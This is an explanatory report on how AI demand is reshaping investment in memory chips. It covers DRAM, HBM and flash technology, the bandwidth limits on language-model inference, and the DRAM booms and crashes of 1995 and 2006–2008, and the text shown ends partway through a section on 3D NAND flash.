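# How the AI hardware boom is changing the development of new memory technologies, and what is likely to last

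## What memory chips do and how the business of making them works

Memory chips hold the data and instructions that a processor works on. Processors can use data much faster than memory can supply it, and the fastest memory costs far too much to use for everything. A computer therefore combines a little very fast memory beside its calculating circuits, a larger and slower working memory, and cheap storage that keeps its contents when the power goes off. A handful of companies make nearly all of these chips, and their industry has swung between shortage and glut for fifty years.

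Since 2023, the builders of AI systems have become the memory industry's most important customers. Language models need a lot of fast memory, and the companies that run them have paid record prices for it. Some of that money goes into new kinds of memory and some into more factories for the old kinds. How much of this investment will still be useful if AI spending falls depends on how the chips work and how their makers earn money.

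### The main types of memory

SRAM (static random-access memory) sits on the processor chip. It stores each bit in a small loop of transistors, usually six, that keeps its state as long as the power stays on. It can be read almost immediately, but it takes up a lot of space on the chip. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024), a primer from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts SRAM at about a twentieth of the density of DRAM and at least a hundred times the cost per byte.

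DRAM, the main working memory of phones, laptops and servers, needs only one transistor and one capacitor per bit. The capacitor holds a tiny charge, about 40,000 electrons when freshly charged, and the charge leaks, so the chip has to read and rewrite every cell as often as every 32 milliseconds. Reading also drains the cell, so a circuit at the end of each line, called the sense amplifier, must detect a very faint signal, strengthen it and write it back, which takes time. DRAM is also hard to shrink, because each capacitor must hold enough charge to detect. Today's capacitors are about 1,000 nanometres tall and a few tens of nanometres wide. At its fastest, the industry fitted a hundred times more bits into the same area every ten years, but Patel and colleagues estimate that density only doubled over the past decade. The 16-gigabit chip cost about $3 a gigabyte when it came out and was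 back at about $3 eight years later.

NAND flash traps charge behind an insulating layer, where it stays for years without power. Forcing charge through that layer takes a high voltage and slowly damages the layer, so flash wears out with repeated writing. Flash is very cheap, but it delivers data in whole pages of several thousand bytes, after a wait hundreds of times longer than DRAM's.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of ordinary DRAM chips, connected by vertical wires and placed right beside the processor. This arrangement leaves room for thousands of connections, where a normal memory module has a few dozen. The cells are no faster than those in other DRAM, but far more data moves at once. In 2024 a gigabyte of HBM cost at least three times as much as a gigabyte of DDR5, the standard DRAM in servers. High-bandwidth flash (HBF) applies the same stacking to NAND.

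Ma and Patterson (2026), both at Google, give rough figures for typical units of each type in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. The fourth column below shows each unit's capacity divided by its bandwidth.

| Unit | Capacity | Read bandwidth | Time to read all of it once | Wait for a read | Tolerance of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 0.03 seconds | 10–100 ns | high |
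| One HBF stack | 512 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 0.3 seconds | thousands of ns | low |
| One DDR5 module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 1.3 seconds | 10–100 ns | high |
| One flash card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | 17 minutes | tens of thousands of ns | low |

The time to read everything is the most important figure in the table for language models, though it hardly matters for most software, which uses only a small part of its data at any moment.

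Nobody sells a memory that is fast, cheap and permanent, because a bit that survives without power has to sit in a state that heat and leakage cannot disturb, and writing a new bit means disturbing that state. The more stable the state, the more voltage or time each write takes, and in many materials the more damage it does. DRAM's state, by contrast, is easy to change and therefore easy to lose. This trade-off varies among new materials. Shim, Mohr and Levis (2026) compared several in *The Kernel's Write*, a Stanford paper on cheaper main memory, and warned that any figure could shift by orders of magnitude with the choice of material and circuit. Resistive memory reads in about 100 nanoseconds, close to DRAM's 80, and could have a low cost per bit, but it takes a microsecond to write and survives only about a million writes. Phase-change memory lasts for about a hundred million writes but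 reads more slowly. STT-MRAM, a magnetic type, comes closest to having everything. It needs no power to hold data, reads and writes in 20 nanoseconds, and hardly wears out, but its cost per bit is high.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A language model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers set during training. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs in two phases that place quite different demands on the hardware.

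Prefill is the reading of the prompt. The processor handles all the prompt's tokens together, so each weight that it fetches from memory does work for thousands of tokens. The speed of calculation sets the pace. Decode is the writing of the answer, one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. For every token the processor fetches the weights, uses each of them once, and starts again. Most of its arithmetic circuits stand idle meanwhile. A simple rule, the roofline model, captures the difference:

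speed ≤ min(P, B × I)

Here P is the chip's peak calculating speed, B its memory bandwidth, and I the number of calculations that each fetched byte allows. Prefill has a large I, so its speed is limited by P. Decode has a small I, so its speed is limited to B × I, far below P. Fetching data also takes far more energy than calculating. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites figures of 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules to fetch 64 bits from DRAM outside the chip and a few picojoules for a calculation on the chip.

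Weights are only part of the traffic. To choose the next token, the model compares the current one with every token so far, using two lists of numbers (a key and a value) for each earlier token in each layer. Recomputing them at every step would be wasteful, so the system stores them, and this store is the KV cache. Its size in bytes is

2 × L × H × D × S × b

where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values), D the numbers per head, S the tokens so far and b the bytes per number. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, worked this out for a typical model with 70 billion weights: 80 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes each. That comes to about 328 kilobytes per token. A text of 128K tokens, roughly a long novel, needs 43 GB. A hundred users with 32K tokens each need about a terabyte,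 which no single processor can hold.

Each decode step also reads the entire cache, which has to move between memory and processor. The same paper calculates that generating a 32K-token answer to a 128K-token prompt moves up to 1.6 million gigabytes of cache.

Software can cut these numbers considerably, which matters for forecasts of demand. Models used to keep separate keys and values for every attention head. Most open models now share them among groups of heads, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek compresses them further, making the cache about a tenth of its original size, according to Patel and Singh. Storing weights and cache in fewer bits also saves memory. So far, developers have used the savings to let models handle longer texts. Meta's Llama 2 accepted 4K tokens, its Llama 3.1 accepted 128K, and commercial models have since gone further.

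### How fast can one chip answer?

Take a processor with eight HBM4 stacks, the arrangement on Nvidia's Rubin chip. The HBM4 standard that JEDEC (2025), the industry's standards body, published allows 8 gigabits a second on each of 2,048 connections. Dividing by eight bits to the byte gives 2,048 GB a second per stack, or 16,384 GB a second for eight. Now let the model read 40 GB of weights for each token, which is what 70 billion weights occupy at about four and a half bits apiece. Then

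16,384 ÷ 40 ≈ 410 tokens a second

is the most that one user can get, however fast the chip calculates. Real systems fall short of it, since no memory delivers its full rated bandwidth all the time.

Operators get around this limit by batching, which means serving many users in step, so that one pass through the weights yields a token for every user. With 32 users and no cache to read, the same chip could in principle produce 32 times 410 tokens a second. But each user has a separate cache, and the chip must read all of them. At the 328 kilobytes per token from above, the bandwidth limits are as follows.

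| Users at once | Text so far, per user | Data read per step | Tokens a second, each | Tokens a second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32K tokens | 51 GB | 323 | 323 |
| 8 | 32K tokens | 126 GB | 130 | 1,040 |
| 32 | 32K tokens | 384 GB | 43 | 1,370 |
| 32 | 1,000 tokens | 50 GB | 325 | 10,400 |

With short texts, each of 32 users in a batch gets nearly the speed that one would get alone. With long texts, the total speed approaches a limit of about 1,530 tokens a second, and every added user slows down all the others. *Exploring the Potential of Ultra-Low-Bit Inference on LLM Accelerators* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which users in a batch share each fetch of the weights, while cache traffic grows with both the number of users and the length of their texts.

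Capacity is also a limit. Thirty-two users with 32K tokens each would just about fill eight 48 GB stacks. Nvidia's older H100 has 80 GB, and *FlashAccel* (2026) reports that it has room for fewer than eight users at a time with Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model. Memory for AI therefore has to be both large and fast, and these two needs favor different designs.

Ma and Patterson report that between 2012 and 2022, the calculating speed of Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Their comparison uses 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need. Language models need only 16 bits or fewer, where chips have gained even more speed, so the gap for AI is probably wider. Two start-ups, Cerebras and Groq, tried to avoid this bottleneck by filling whole chips with SRAM and leaving out HBM. Models soon outgrew the SRAM, and both companies had to add external DRAM.

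### Fixed costs and the price cycle

A memory maker spends most of its money before it sells a chip. It builds a factory with dust-free halls, fills it with machines, and runs it day and night for years. Micron, the largest American maker, recorded depreciation, the yearly charge for the wear and ageing of what it has already bought, of $7.8 billion in both 2023 and 2024 and $8.4 billion in 2025, according to *Segment and Other Information* in its accounts. Prices vary much more. In a filing that predates the present shortage, Micron reported that over five years its average DRAM price had risen by as much as a low-teens percentage in a year and fallen by as much as a high-40s percentage. For NAND, the range was from a rise in the low 30s to a fall in the low 50s.

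Buyers can easily switch suppliers because standards make one company's DDR5 a near-perfect substitute for another's. When chips are plentiful, they buy from whichever supplier charges least. Morningstar's analyst profile *Micron Technology Inc MU* finds that Micron lacks a cost advantage over rivals that would bring it steady profits.

When chips are scarce, the same structure produces very large profits. Micron's revenue rose from $9.3 billion in the quarter to May 2025 to $23.9 billion in the quarter to February 2026, according to the quarterly accounts on Google Finance, while its cost of goods sold rose only from $5.8 billion to $6.1 billion. The small rise in costs suggests that Micron was charging much more for its chips rather than making many more of them. In Micron's own results, gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of goods sold, rose from 56.0% to 74.4% in a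 single quarter. Margins could fall just as sharply if prices dropped.

Suppose a gigabyte costs $3 to make, with $2 covering machines the company already owns and $1 covering materials, power and wages. If the price drops to $1.50, the company books a loss of $1.50 on every gigabyte, but stopping the line would lose it $2, because the machines still have to be paid for. So it keeps running, as do its competitors, and the price can fall towards $1 before anyone has a clear reason to stop. Micron acknowledges in its filing that its prices have at times been lower than its manufacturing costs. Companies also keep running because one that cuts output bears the whole cost of the cut, while the higher price benefits every rival. Unit costs also tend to fall with accumulated output, so a maker that pauses can come back at a disadvantage.

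This ruined most of the industry. More than twenty companies made DRAM in the mid-1990s, and by 2024 the top three (Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, and Micron) sold over 95% of it. Three firms should find it easier than twenty to hold back supply in a slump, though each still has the same incentive not to.

The slowdown in shrinking has made shortages harder to end. When makers could double the bits on a chip every eighteen months, existing factories produced more bits each year, and costs fell quickly enough to soften a price rise. Patel and colleagues argue that building new factories is now the only way to add DRAM supply, and that takes years. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026) reported that Micron would spend over $25 billion on plant and equipment that financial year, and over $10 billion more in the next. By the end of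 September, Micron expected to spend about $25 billion in the first half of that next year alone. *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026), an account of its investor call on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reported that most of the increase was for new buildings, intended to relieve shortages from 2028 onwards. Makers therefore have to decide how much to invest based on today's prices, though they will sell the chips at the prices of 2028 or later. Because competitors see the same prices and invest at the same time, their new factories tend to open together.

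### Does a larger market buy research or factories?

Larger markets tend to draw more invention, which economists call the market-size effect. The best-known measurement concerns medicines. Because good drugs enlarge their own markets, *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) used a change that the drugs could not have caused. As the American baby boomers aged, the market for medicines taken by young people shrank and the market for those taken by middle-aged people grew. A potential market 1% larger was associated with about 6% more new drugs overall, about 4% more excluding generics, and 4% to 6% more drugs with a new active ingredient.

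People often quote the "4 to 6 percent" from the abstract of their earlier draft, which also counted generics. The figure sounds more dramatic than it is because it is measured against the potential market, which counts only people and their incomes. In a second set of data, a 1% larger potential market came with about 4% more actual sales, so new drugs increased roughly in proportion to sales. Later estimates are lower. Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues found in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* that a 10% larger market brings only about 2.5% more new treatments, and the published version of their study puts earlier estimates at around 5% for the same increase.

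Acemoglu and Linn's result for drugs may not carry over to memory. Their model reduces to the formula n = aY − r, where n is the rate of new products, Y is customers' income and r is the interest rate. The term a combines customers' spending habits, the profit margin and the productivity of research, so if the science is hard, a is small and a large market adds few new products. The model also assumes that any firm can do research. Outsiders do all of it, because a better product would only replace profits that the leading firm already earns, but DRAM has few outsiders left. Drug research also seemed to run 10 to 20 years ahead of the market. That is possible because the number of fifty-year-olds in 2040 can be predicted well today, but nobody has a comparable forecast of AI spending.

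Micron's accounts suggest that it puts factories ahead of research. For the quarter to May 2026, Micron (2026) reported $7.1 billion of capital spending and $1.7 billion of total operating expenses, including research. The Chinese newswire 财联社 (2026) reports in *美光第四财季业绩、下季指引均超预期，盘后股价小幅震荡* that in the quarter to 3 September 2026, revenue was 379% higher than a year earlier and research spending was about 83% higher, at $1.91 billion. Research fell as a share of revenue, from about 9% to 3.5%. The reason is that, with gross margins of 87%, another wafer of a chip that customers already want pays for itself almost at once. A new kind of memory cell takes years to earn anything, and in the meantime it competes for engineers and cleanroom space.

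Still, an 83% increase in research spending in one year is large. New factories also use the newest manufacturing methods, so research and factory spending are less distinct than they appear in the accounts. And revenue that has risen mostly because of higher prices may be a poor guide to how large a market the company expects in ten years.

### Three senses of "durable"

An advance in memory can outlast a boom as a product, as a manufacturing method or as knowledge.

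A memory technology lasts as a product if people keep buying it after AI spending falls, at a price that covers the cost of making it. This is the strictest test, and passing it depends on whether the technology is useful in phones, cars, ordinary servers or scientific computers. Sales at a loss during a glut are weak evidence that it will last.

A memory technology lasts as a manufacturing method if other products adopt the technique, even if the original product fades. DRAM is well suited to this because HBM, DDR5 and the low-power memory in phones use similar cells and differ almost entirely in the surrounding circuits. A better way to make the cell for one will usually work for the others.

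Knowledge is the loosest of the three, since almost any failed project can be said to have taught somebody something. The claim is worth making only when a later design can be shown to have drawn on the earlier work. The sense amplifier shows how such a claim can be wrong. Karl Stein developed the first modern version at Siemens in 1971 and presented it at a conference in California, where, according to Patel and colleagues, the audience overlooked it. Siemens had no use for the circuit and moved Stein to other work. Some years later Robert Proebsting, at the American company Mostek, independently had the same idea, and by 1977 Mostek's chip led the market. Every DRAM chip sold today still depends on a circuit of this kind, but not as a result of Siemens's spending.

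## The DRAM booms of 1995 and 2006 and the crashes that followed

Before AI, demand for personal computers twice led to memory shortages, record profits and heavy factory building. The booms peaked in 1995 and 2006. Prices collapsed after both, and several companies that had built factories near the peaks sold them, closed them or went bankrupt. Enough time has passed to see which investments from those booms stayed in use.

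### The personal-computer boom of 1995

DRAM prices usually fall 25% to 30% a year, according to *Memory-Chip Prices Rebound a Little Bit After 80 Percent Drop* (The Christian Science Monitor, October 1996), but they hardly fell in the early 1990s. *Price Measures for Semiconductor Devices* (Aizcorbe, 2001), a study from the US Federal Reserve, builds price indexes that compare each chip only with itself, so that improvements in the product do not hide price declines. Its index for memory chips changed little in 1993, 1994 or 1995. Meanwhile, makers' costs kept falling, and Micron later told investors that this had raised its margins.

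Some people took the good years for a permanent change. In 1995 Gene Norrett, head of semiconductor research at the market-research firm Dataquest, told a conference in Eindhoven that the industry's old cycle no longer applied. He expected world chip sales to double from $136 billion that year to $273 billion in 2000, and called the curve a "semiconductor stairway to heaven". Memory prices began to plunge barely six months after the speech, which the Dutch trade paper Computable recalled three years later.

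Memory makers had built more factories in the first half of the 1990s than a slowing computer market needed. The wholesale price of a 16-megabit chip fell from $70 to $7 in about a year, then recovered to between $12 and $14. Micron's older 4-megabit chip lost 78% of its price between December 1995 and August 1996. That October, one analyst told the Monitor that the worst of the decline was over. Two months later, The Motley Fool's *Fool Conference Call Synopsis* reported that Micron had more than doubled its output in a year, while its price per megabit had fallen 84%. At that price, doubling output would bring in only about a third of the earlier revenue. Micron's price per megabit fell 75% over its 1997 financial year and another 25% in the following quarter, according to the trade news service Tech Monitor.

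Figures for this crash vary with what people measured. Aizcorbe's index, which covers every type of memory chip but only contract prices, fell by 45% to 55% in 1997 and 1998. The US government's producer price index fell by less than 30%. In *The DRAM crash of 2008*, Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at VLSI Research, counts 1997 and 1998 as the first time the price of a DRAM bit fell by half or more two years in a row.

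Demand kept growing during the slump. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Dynamic Random Access Memory Semiconductors of One Megabit and Above From Taiwan* (1999), which resulted from a complaint by Micron against its Taiwanese rivals, reports that American consumption, measured in bits, rose by about 370% between 1996 and 1998, but supply still outpaced it. The Commission explained that demand grows smoothly while supply grows in jumps, since every new factory or smaller chip design adds a great deal of output at once. Earlier slumps had lasted about a year, but this one lasted about three.

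The slump lasted as long as it did partly because makers kept adding output. Dataquest's *DRAM Supply/Demand Quarterly Statistics* (January 1998) describes Korean and Japanese companies moving production to the new 64-megabit chip in late 1997. That chip was already oversupplied, but the glut of 16-megabit chips was worse, and American and Taiwanese companies were still increasing their output of those. Dataquest expected supply and demand to balance by the end of 1998 only if makers held back their spending, and it thought the Asian financial crisis made such restraint more likely. In the short run, though, the crisis lowered dollar prices further by weakening Asian currencies.

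The recovery was uneven. Tech Monitor reported that the price of a 64-megabit chip fell from $18 at the start of 1998 to $7.80 in June, rose after Korean and Japanese makers cut production, and then fell below $5 the next year. In September 1998 Micron told investors that it had raised prices for the first time in three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Micron Boosts Prices on Memory Chips*. By July 1999 American makers were rationing supplies to their regular customers.

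In June 1998 Texas Instruments agreed to sell its memory business to Micron for shares and debt worth about $800 million, according to Texas Instruments' *Form 8-K* (1998). Micron got plants in Italy, Texas and Singapore and stakes in two joint ventures. Texas Instruments also lent Micron $750 million to bring Micron's manufacturing methods to those plants. Texas Instruments closed the Texas plant, which Micron kept for the next upturn, and announced 3,500 job cuts across the company. Mitsubishi closed its American DRAM plant in the same period, and IBM sold Toshiba its share of another.

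### From shortage to glut, 2006 to 2008

The next boom followed a slump. In *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle*, a case study from Seoul National University, Lee (2015) describes how DRAM prices plunged in September 2005 and Samsung, the largest maker, switched some of its DRAM lines to NAND flash. Samsung had secretly agreed to supply Apple with flash for a new music player, the iPod Nano. Sales of personal computers then far exceeded computer makers' forecasts. China had become the world's second-largest market, and the Chinese New Year added a second busy season after Christmas. With some of its lines now making flash, the industry ran short of DRAM.

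Profits rose quickly. In the last quarter of 2006, Samsung had an operating margin of 31%, Micron 12%, and Powerchip, a Taiwanese company that bought its technology from other companies and did no research, 43%. Makers also remembered the surge in demand that Windows 95 had set off, and they expected Windows Vista, due in January 2007, to at least double the memory in an average computer.

They had several more reasons to build. A 12-inch wafer, the silicon disc on which chips are printed, holds far more chips than an 8-inch one, and companies with more 12-inch plants were earning more. Samsung's rivals had also formed three alliances with partners in Taiwan and China, and each alliance had about 21% or 22% of the market, against Samsung's 24%. One rival, Japan's Elpida, announced that it meant to overtake Samsung after 2010 and planned four new 12-inch plants with Powerchip. Money was easy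 to borrow, and Taiwanese lenders and investors put about $25 billion into Taiwan's DRAM companies. Lee notes that these companies had little research or sales capability of their own. They had factory space to offer foreign partners, so they kept adding more.

Hutcheson (2010), in *DRAM Bubbles*, gives the totals for the industry. He measures production and capacity by the area of silicon.

| Year | Change in DRAM sales | Share of capacity in use | Change in production | Change in capacity |
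|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | −5% | 93% | +16% | +15% |
| 2006 | +32% | 98% | +16% | +11% |
| 2007 | −7% | 90% | +31% | +41% |
| 2008 | −23% | 85% | +21% | +29% |
| 2009 | −6% | 79% | −23% | −17% |

Makers ordered new capacity in the good year, but it arrived in the bad years that followed. Silicon area understates the increase in output, because makers were also fitting more bits onto each wafer. Lee cites an estimate that moving from 70-nanometre to 60-nanometre circuits raised output per wafer by about 30%. A company that made that move while processing 31% more silicon would have produced about 1.7 times as many bits as the year before (1.31 × 1.3).

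Windows Vista brought no surge in DRAM demand. By April 2007 contract prices were close to the cash cost of making the chips, and by the second quarter nearly every maker except Samsung was losing money. Most makers kept to their investment plans anyway. Samsung could have switched lines to flash, as it had in 2005, but chose to defend its position and produced 31% more DRAM in that quarter than a year earlier. Reporters called the contest a chicken game, after the dare in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. The first large cuts in output came in September 2008. Lee puts the industry's losses in the first three quarters of 2008 at $8 billion.

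### The collapse after Lehman

On 15 September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Spot prices for DRAM fell 21% within a week, and Hutcheson calculates that from then until December prices fell at a rate of 40.1% a quarter. Each quarter at that rate leaves 59.9% of the starting price. A full year of it would leave

0.599 × 0.599 × 0.599 × 0.599 ≈ 0.13

which is a fall of 87%, and after two years less than 2% of the price would remain. The 87% is an annual rate and not what happened over the year, since the rate lasted only about four months. From January to August prices had slipped by just 4.0% a quarter. Eight months at the slow rate and four at the fast one leave about 45% of the January price, which agrees with the 55% decline for 2008 in Hutcheson's earlier note. By the end of the year some chips sold for less than the materials in them.

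Hutcheson and Lee disagree about the cause. *The DRAM crash of 2008* treats it as a shock from the wider economy, unlike earlier slumps, which came from oversupply. Hutcheson matches the two big price falls to the freeze in lending between banks in August 2007 and to Lehman's failure a year later. He adds that hardly anyone saw them coming. In January 2007 an analyst at the research firm Gartner forecast that DRAM revenue would grow 16.1% that year, but it fell about 7%. Lee blames the expansion of factories. The dates support Lee's account of how the slump began, because capacity grew 41% in 2007 and prices had fallen close to cash cost by April, four months before the lending freeze. The financial crisis better explains why companies failed. Makers that had borrowed to expand still owed interest, and banks would no longer lend them the money to pay it.

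The German DRAM maker Qimonda declared bankruptcy on 23 January 2009. Taiwan's makers lost their foreign partners' orders, and that March ProMOS was using 15% of its 12-inch capacity and Powerchip 23%, against Samsung's 89%. Taiwan's government proposed merging the local companies into one, but their owners could not agree. Japan's government put 30 billion yen into Elpida. Prices recovered in 2009, when makers finally cut both production and capacity, but they soon oversupplied the market again as each moved to smaller circuits. Elpida filed for protection from its creditors in February 2012, owing $5.6 billion, and Micron completed its purchase of the company in 2013. Samsung stayed profitable from 2010 to 2012 largely because it sold memory for phones and servers to buyers who paid more.

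### Why makers expanded into losses

High fixed costs explain why a maker runs an existing factory at a loss. To explain why it would build another one, economists usually turn to the learning curve. Early in a chip's life as much as 90% of output can be defective, and the share can drop below 10% as engineers find and fix the faults. Cost per good chip falls with it. The usual formula is

c = c₁ × E^(−b)

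where c is the cost of a chip, c₁ the cost at the start, E the accumulated experience and b a measure of how fast the maker learns. Every doubling of E multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

Each chip made today therefore makes all later chips a little cheaper. If a chip costs $3 to make and the experience gained from it will save 70 cents on future production, its real cost to the company is $2.30. Selling it for $2.50 is then sensible, even though the accounts show a loss.

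The best-known measurement comes from Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*. They had quarterly shipments for 32 companies and seven generations of DRAM from 1974 to 1992, but no costs. They inferred costs from prices and market shares, using a model in which each company chooses its output while taking its rivals' output as given. In that model a company's cost, after subtracting future savings, equals

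price × (1 − market share ÷ 1.8)

where 1.8 is the assumed percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. A company with 18% of the market must then have costs 10% below the price. Following these inferred costs over time, Irwin and Klenow found that costs fell by about 20% on average with each doubling of experience. Estimates for single generations ranged from 10% to 27%.

The average learning rate is steadier than the rates for individual chips. Allowing for a general time trend lowered the estimated rate for the 1-megabit chip from 18% to 1% and raised the rate for the 4-megabit chip from 19% to 32%. A later study of DRAM, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found that learning was weaker after accounting for companies making several products at once, and that it was strongest early in a chip's life.

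Companies also learned from each other. A company learned about a third as much from a chip made by a rival, at home or abroad, as from one of its own. This shrinks the reward for being bigger in the chicken game. Suppose one company has made 20% of all the chips of some generation and another has made 10%. Counting rivals' chips at 0.3 each, the first has experience of 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.44 and the second has 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.37. With b at 0.32, the larger company's costs are only about 5% lower. That helps in a business that sells near cost, but it is a small return on doubling one's factories.

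The advantage did not last either. Irwin and Klenow tested whether experience with one generation of DRAM lowered the cost of the next, and found an important effect in two of seven cases (from the 4-kilobit to the 16-kilobit chip, and from the 256-kilobit to the 1-megabit chip). Seven companies without earlier experience entered the market successfully with the 64-kilobit chip, while five others left. Irwin and Klenow concluded that, with product cycles of three to five years, the gains from any policy to promote the industry would probably be short-lived.

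The learning curve therefore justifies selling at a loss only if the losses pay off before the next generation arrives. In 2007 and 2008 they did not, so makers must have had other motives. Lee stresses that they had watched the largest company stay profitable through one slump after another and concluded that being large would protect them. Moving to bigger wafers or smaller circuits also looked like the quickest way out of a loss for each company, but the glut got worse when they all did it. Hutcheson adds that cutting production raises the cost per chip and gives up market share, and that companies often judge managers on both. A manager who keeps producing can blame the market for the loss.

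### What stayed in use

Most of what a factory learns from making a particular chip concerns that chip and loses its value when the chip does, so a boom may leave little lasting skill behind. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that companies lose some of this knowledge even when they move a process from the site that developed it to another factory. They also found that learning comes from engineers working deliberately on defects and does not follow automatically from making more chips.

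By contrast, Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that learning between generations was pervasive in EPROM, an older type of permanent memory. DRAM may also have changed after 1992, when Irwin and Klenow's data end. A former head of Samsung's memory division recalled that until then a different company led almost every generation, first NEC, then Toshiba, then Hitachi. Samsung took the lead in 1992 and kept it for more than two decades. Lee credits this to lower costs and to the cash that let Samsung invest during slumps, when its rivals could not. Samsung's long lead therefore shows that some advantages outlast a single generation, but it does not prove that experience began to carry over.

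The larger wafers stayed in use after the booms. An 8-inch wafer has 1.8 times the area of a 6-inch one, and a 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one. By 1999 makers had abandoned or converted most of their remaining 6-inch lines, and in the boom of 2006 they rushed to build 12-inch plants, which remain the standard today. A factory can use larger wafers for any chip it makes, so they stay useful from one product generation to the next. The booms were only partly responsible for the change. Samsung was the first to adopt 12-inch wafers when they became available in the late 1990s, and Micron converted all its factories to 8-inch wafers while prices were collapsing in 1996. The high profits of 2006 mainly helped companies that had been unable to afford the change.

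Qimonda left behind a DRAM cell design, the buried wordline, which it introduced in 2008. A wordline is the wire that switches on the transistors in a row of cells. Makers used to run wordlines along the surface of the silicon, but Qimonda sank them into trenches below it. Current has to travel around the bottom of the trench, so its path stays long and little of it leaks, even when the cell takes up less room. The buried wire also sits farther from the bitline, which carries the signal to the sense amplifier. This reduces electrical interference between the two wires, so a smaller capacitor can still give a readable signal.

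Qimonda went bankrupt before it could benefit much from the design, but Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all adopted buried wordlines for their later chips. They may not have taken the idea from Qimonda. Samsung had been sinking part of the transistor into the silicon for several years before 2008, and several companies may have reached the same answer because they faced the same problem, as happened with the sense amplifier. Qimonda's clearest influence was on the Chinese DRAM maker CXMT, which drew on its patents and technical documents.

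### Would three survivors end the cycle?

Lee finished his paper in May 2015, when Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were nearly alone in the market. Prices had been stable since 2013, and all three were very profitable and holding back on new capacity. He argued that violent cycles lead to this outcome. Crashes remove the companies with the most debt and the leader's share grows, until few enough companies are left to keep their investment in step and the cycle disappears. This would happen only if new companies found it ever harder to enter and no outside technology replaced DRAM. The cost of a factory, which rose from about $4 million in 1971 to $3 billion in 2004, seemed to guarantee the first condition.

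Lee acknowledged that he had only one case to go on. His evidence for the calm also covered only about two years, in an industry where good years had often looked permanent. Norrett's stairway to heaven was one example. In *Memory Gluts*, published a month after Lee's final revision, Hutcheson admitted that he had wrongly predicted in 2000 and again in 2008 that consolidation would tame the market. By June 2015 DRAM prices were collapsing again.

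Hutcheson objected mainly that having few sellers affects only supply, while gluts begin when demand weakens. Smaller circuits were still raising output, usually by more than makers had planned. He also doubted that the three would hold back. Members of an oligopoly gain by cheating, and DRAM makers had often claimed to be restraining capacity while secretly adding to it. The oil cartel OPEC had relied on Saudi Arabia, its largest producer, to cut output for everyone else. Samsung had usually done the opposite, using gluts to win market share, and was equipping a large new DRAM factory at the time.

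Hutcheson's own figures partly support Lee. In 2009 makers cut production by 23%, and the price per bit rose 77% between January and December, although annual sales fell. Samsung had the cash to expand that year but did not, which Hutcheson took as a sign that makers were putting profit before market share. But the cuts came only after two years of heavy losses, and he warned that makers might not repeat them once lenders had money again.

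Later prices partly supported each of these views. IC Insights' *DRAM on track to be worst performing market in 2016* reports that the average price of a DRAM chip rose 48% in 2013 and 26% in 2014, and forecasts a 16% fall for 2016. Those are large swings for a market that had supposedly settled down, and larger ones followed from 2017. The long-run trend did change, however. IC Insights' *Are the Major DRAM Suppliers Stunting DRAM Demand?* (2018) reports that the price per bit fell by an average of 33% a year from 1978 to 2012, but by only 3% a year from 2012 to 2017. Having three sellers probably helped to keep prices up. So did the slowdown in shrinking memory cells over the same years, which would have slowed the fall in prices even if there had been twenty sellers.

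## 3D flash memory through the booms and busts of 2016 to 2023

NAND flash reached the limits of shrinking at about the same time as DRAM. Its makers responded by stacking cells in layers, dozens at first and later hundreds, instead of continuing to shrink them. Most of the industry made the change during the boom of 2016 to 2018 and kept adding layers through the slumps of 2019 and 2022 to 2023, when prices collapsed.

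### Why flat flash stopped shrinking

A flat flash chip has one layer of cells. For decades, makers fitted more data onto it by printing the cells smaller and closer together, until the smallest features were about 15 nanometres. According to *What is the 3D Flash Memory “BiCS FLASH™”?*, a guide from Kioxia, Toshiba's former memory business, current leaked between neighbouring cells at that size, and each cell held so few electrons that losing a handful could corrupt the data. Samsung (2013) also said that interference between neighbouring cells made denser chips less reliable and slower to develop.

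The cost of a bit of flash had been falling by about 40% a year, but in *Bit Cost Scalable Technology with Punch and Plug Process* (2007), Tanaka, Kido and colleagues at Toshiba predicted that it would soon start to rise as cells shrank further, because printing smaller features needed more expensive machines and more steps. The survey *Errors in Flash-Memory-Based Solid-State Drives* (2017) later described the continued shrinking of flat flash as difficult for makers to sustain.

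### One set of holes through every layer

Tanaka and colleagues calculated that stacking flat layers of memory cells one at a time would stop lowering the cost per bit beyond three layers, and might even raise it. Each layer would need several rounds of the finest printing and its own driver transistors, which take up space on the chip, and would add faults.

Toshiba's method needs only a few rounds of fine printing, however many layers the chip has. The factory covers the wafer with alternating sheets of conductor and insulator, which need no fine pattern. It then etches a dense array of holes through the whole stack at once, lines each hole with thin films of oxide, silicon nitride and oxide, and fills the rest with silicon. A memory cell forms wherever a silicon pillar passes through a conducting sheet, with the sheet controlling the cell and the nitride holding the charge. At the edge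 of the array, the factory cuts the sheets into a staircase so that a vertical wire can reach each one.

Leaving out faults and wasted space, the cost per bit is proportional to

Cf ÷ n + Cv

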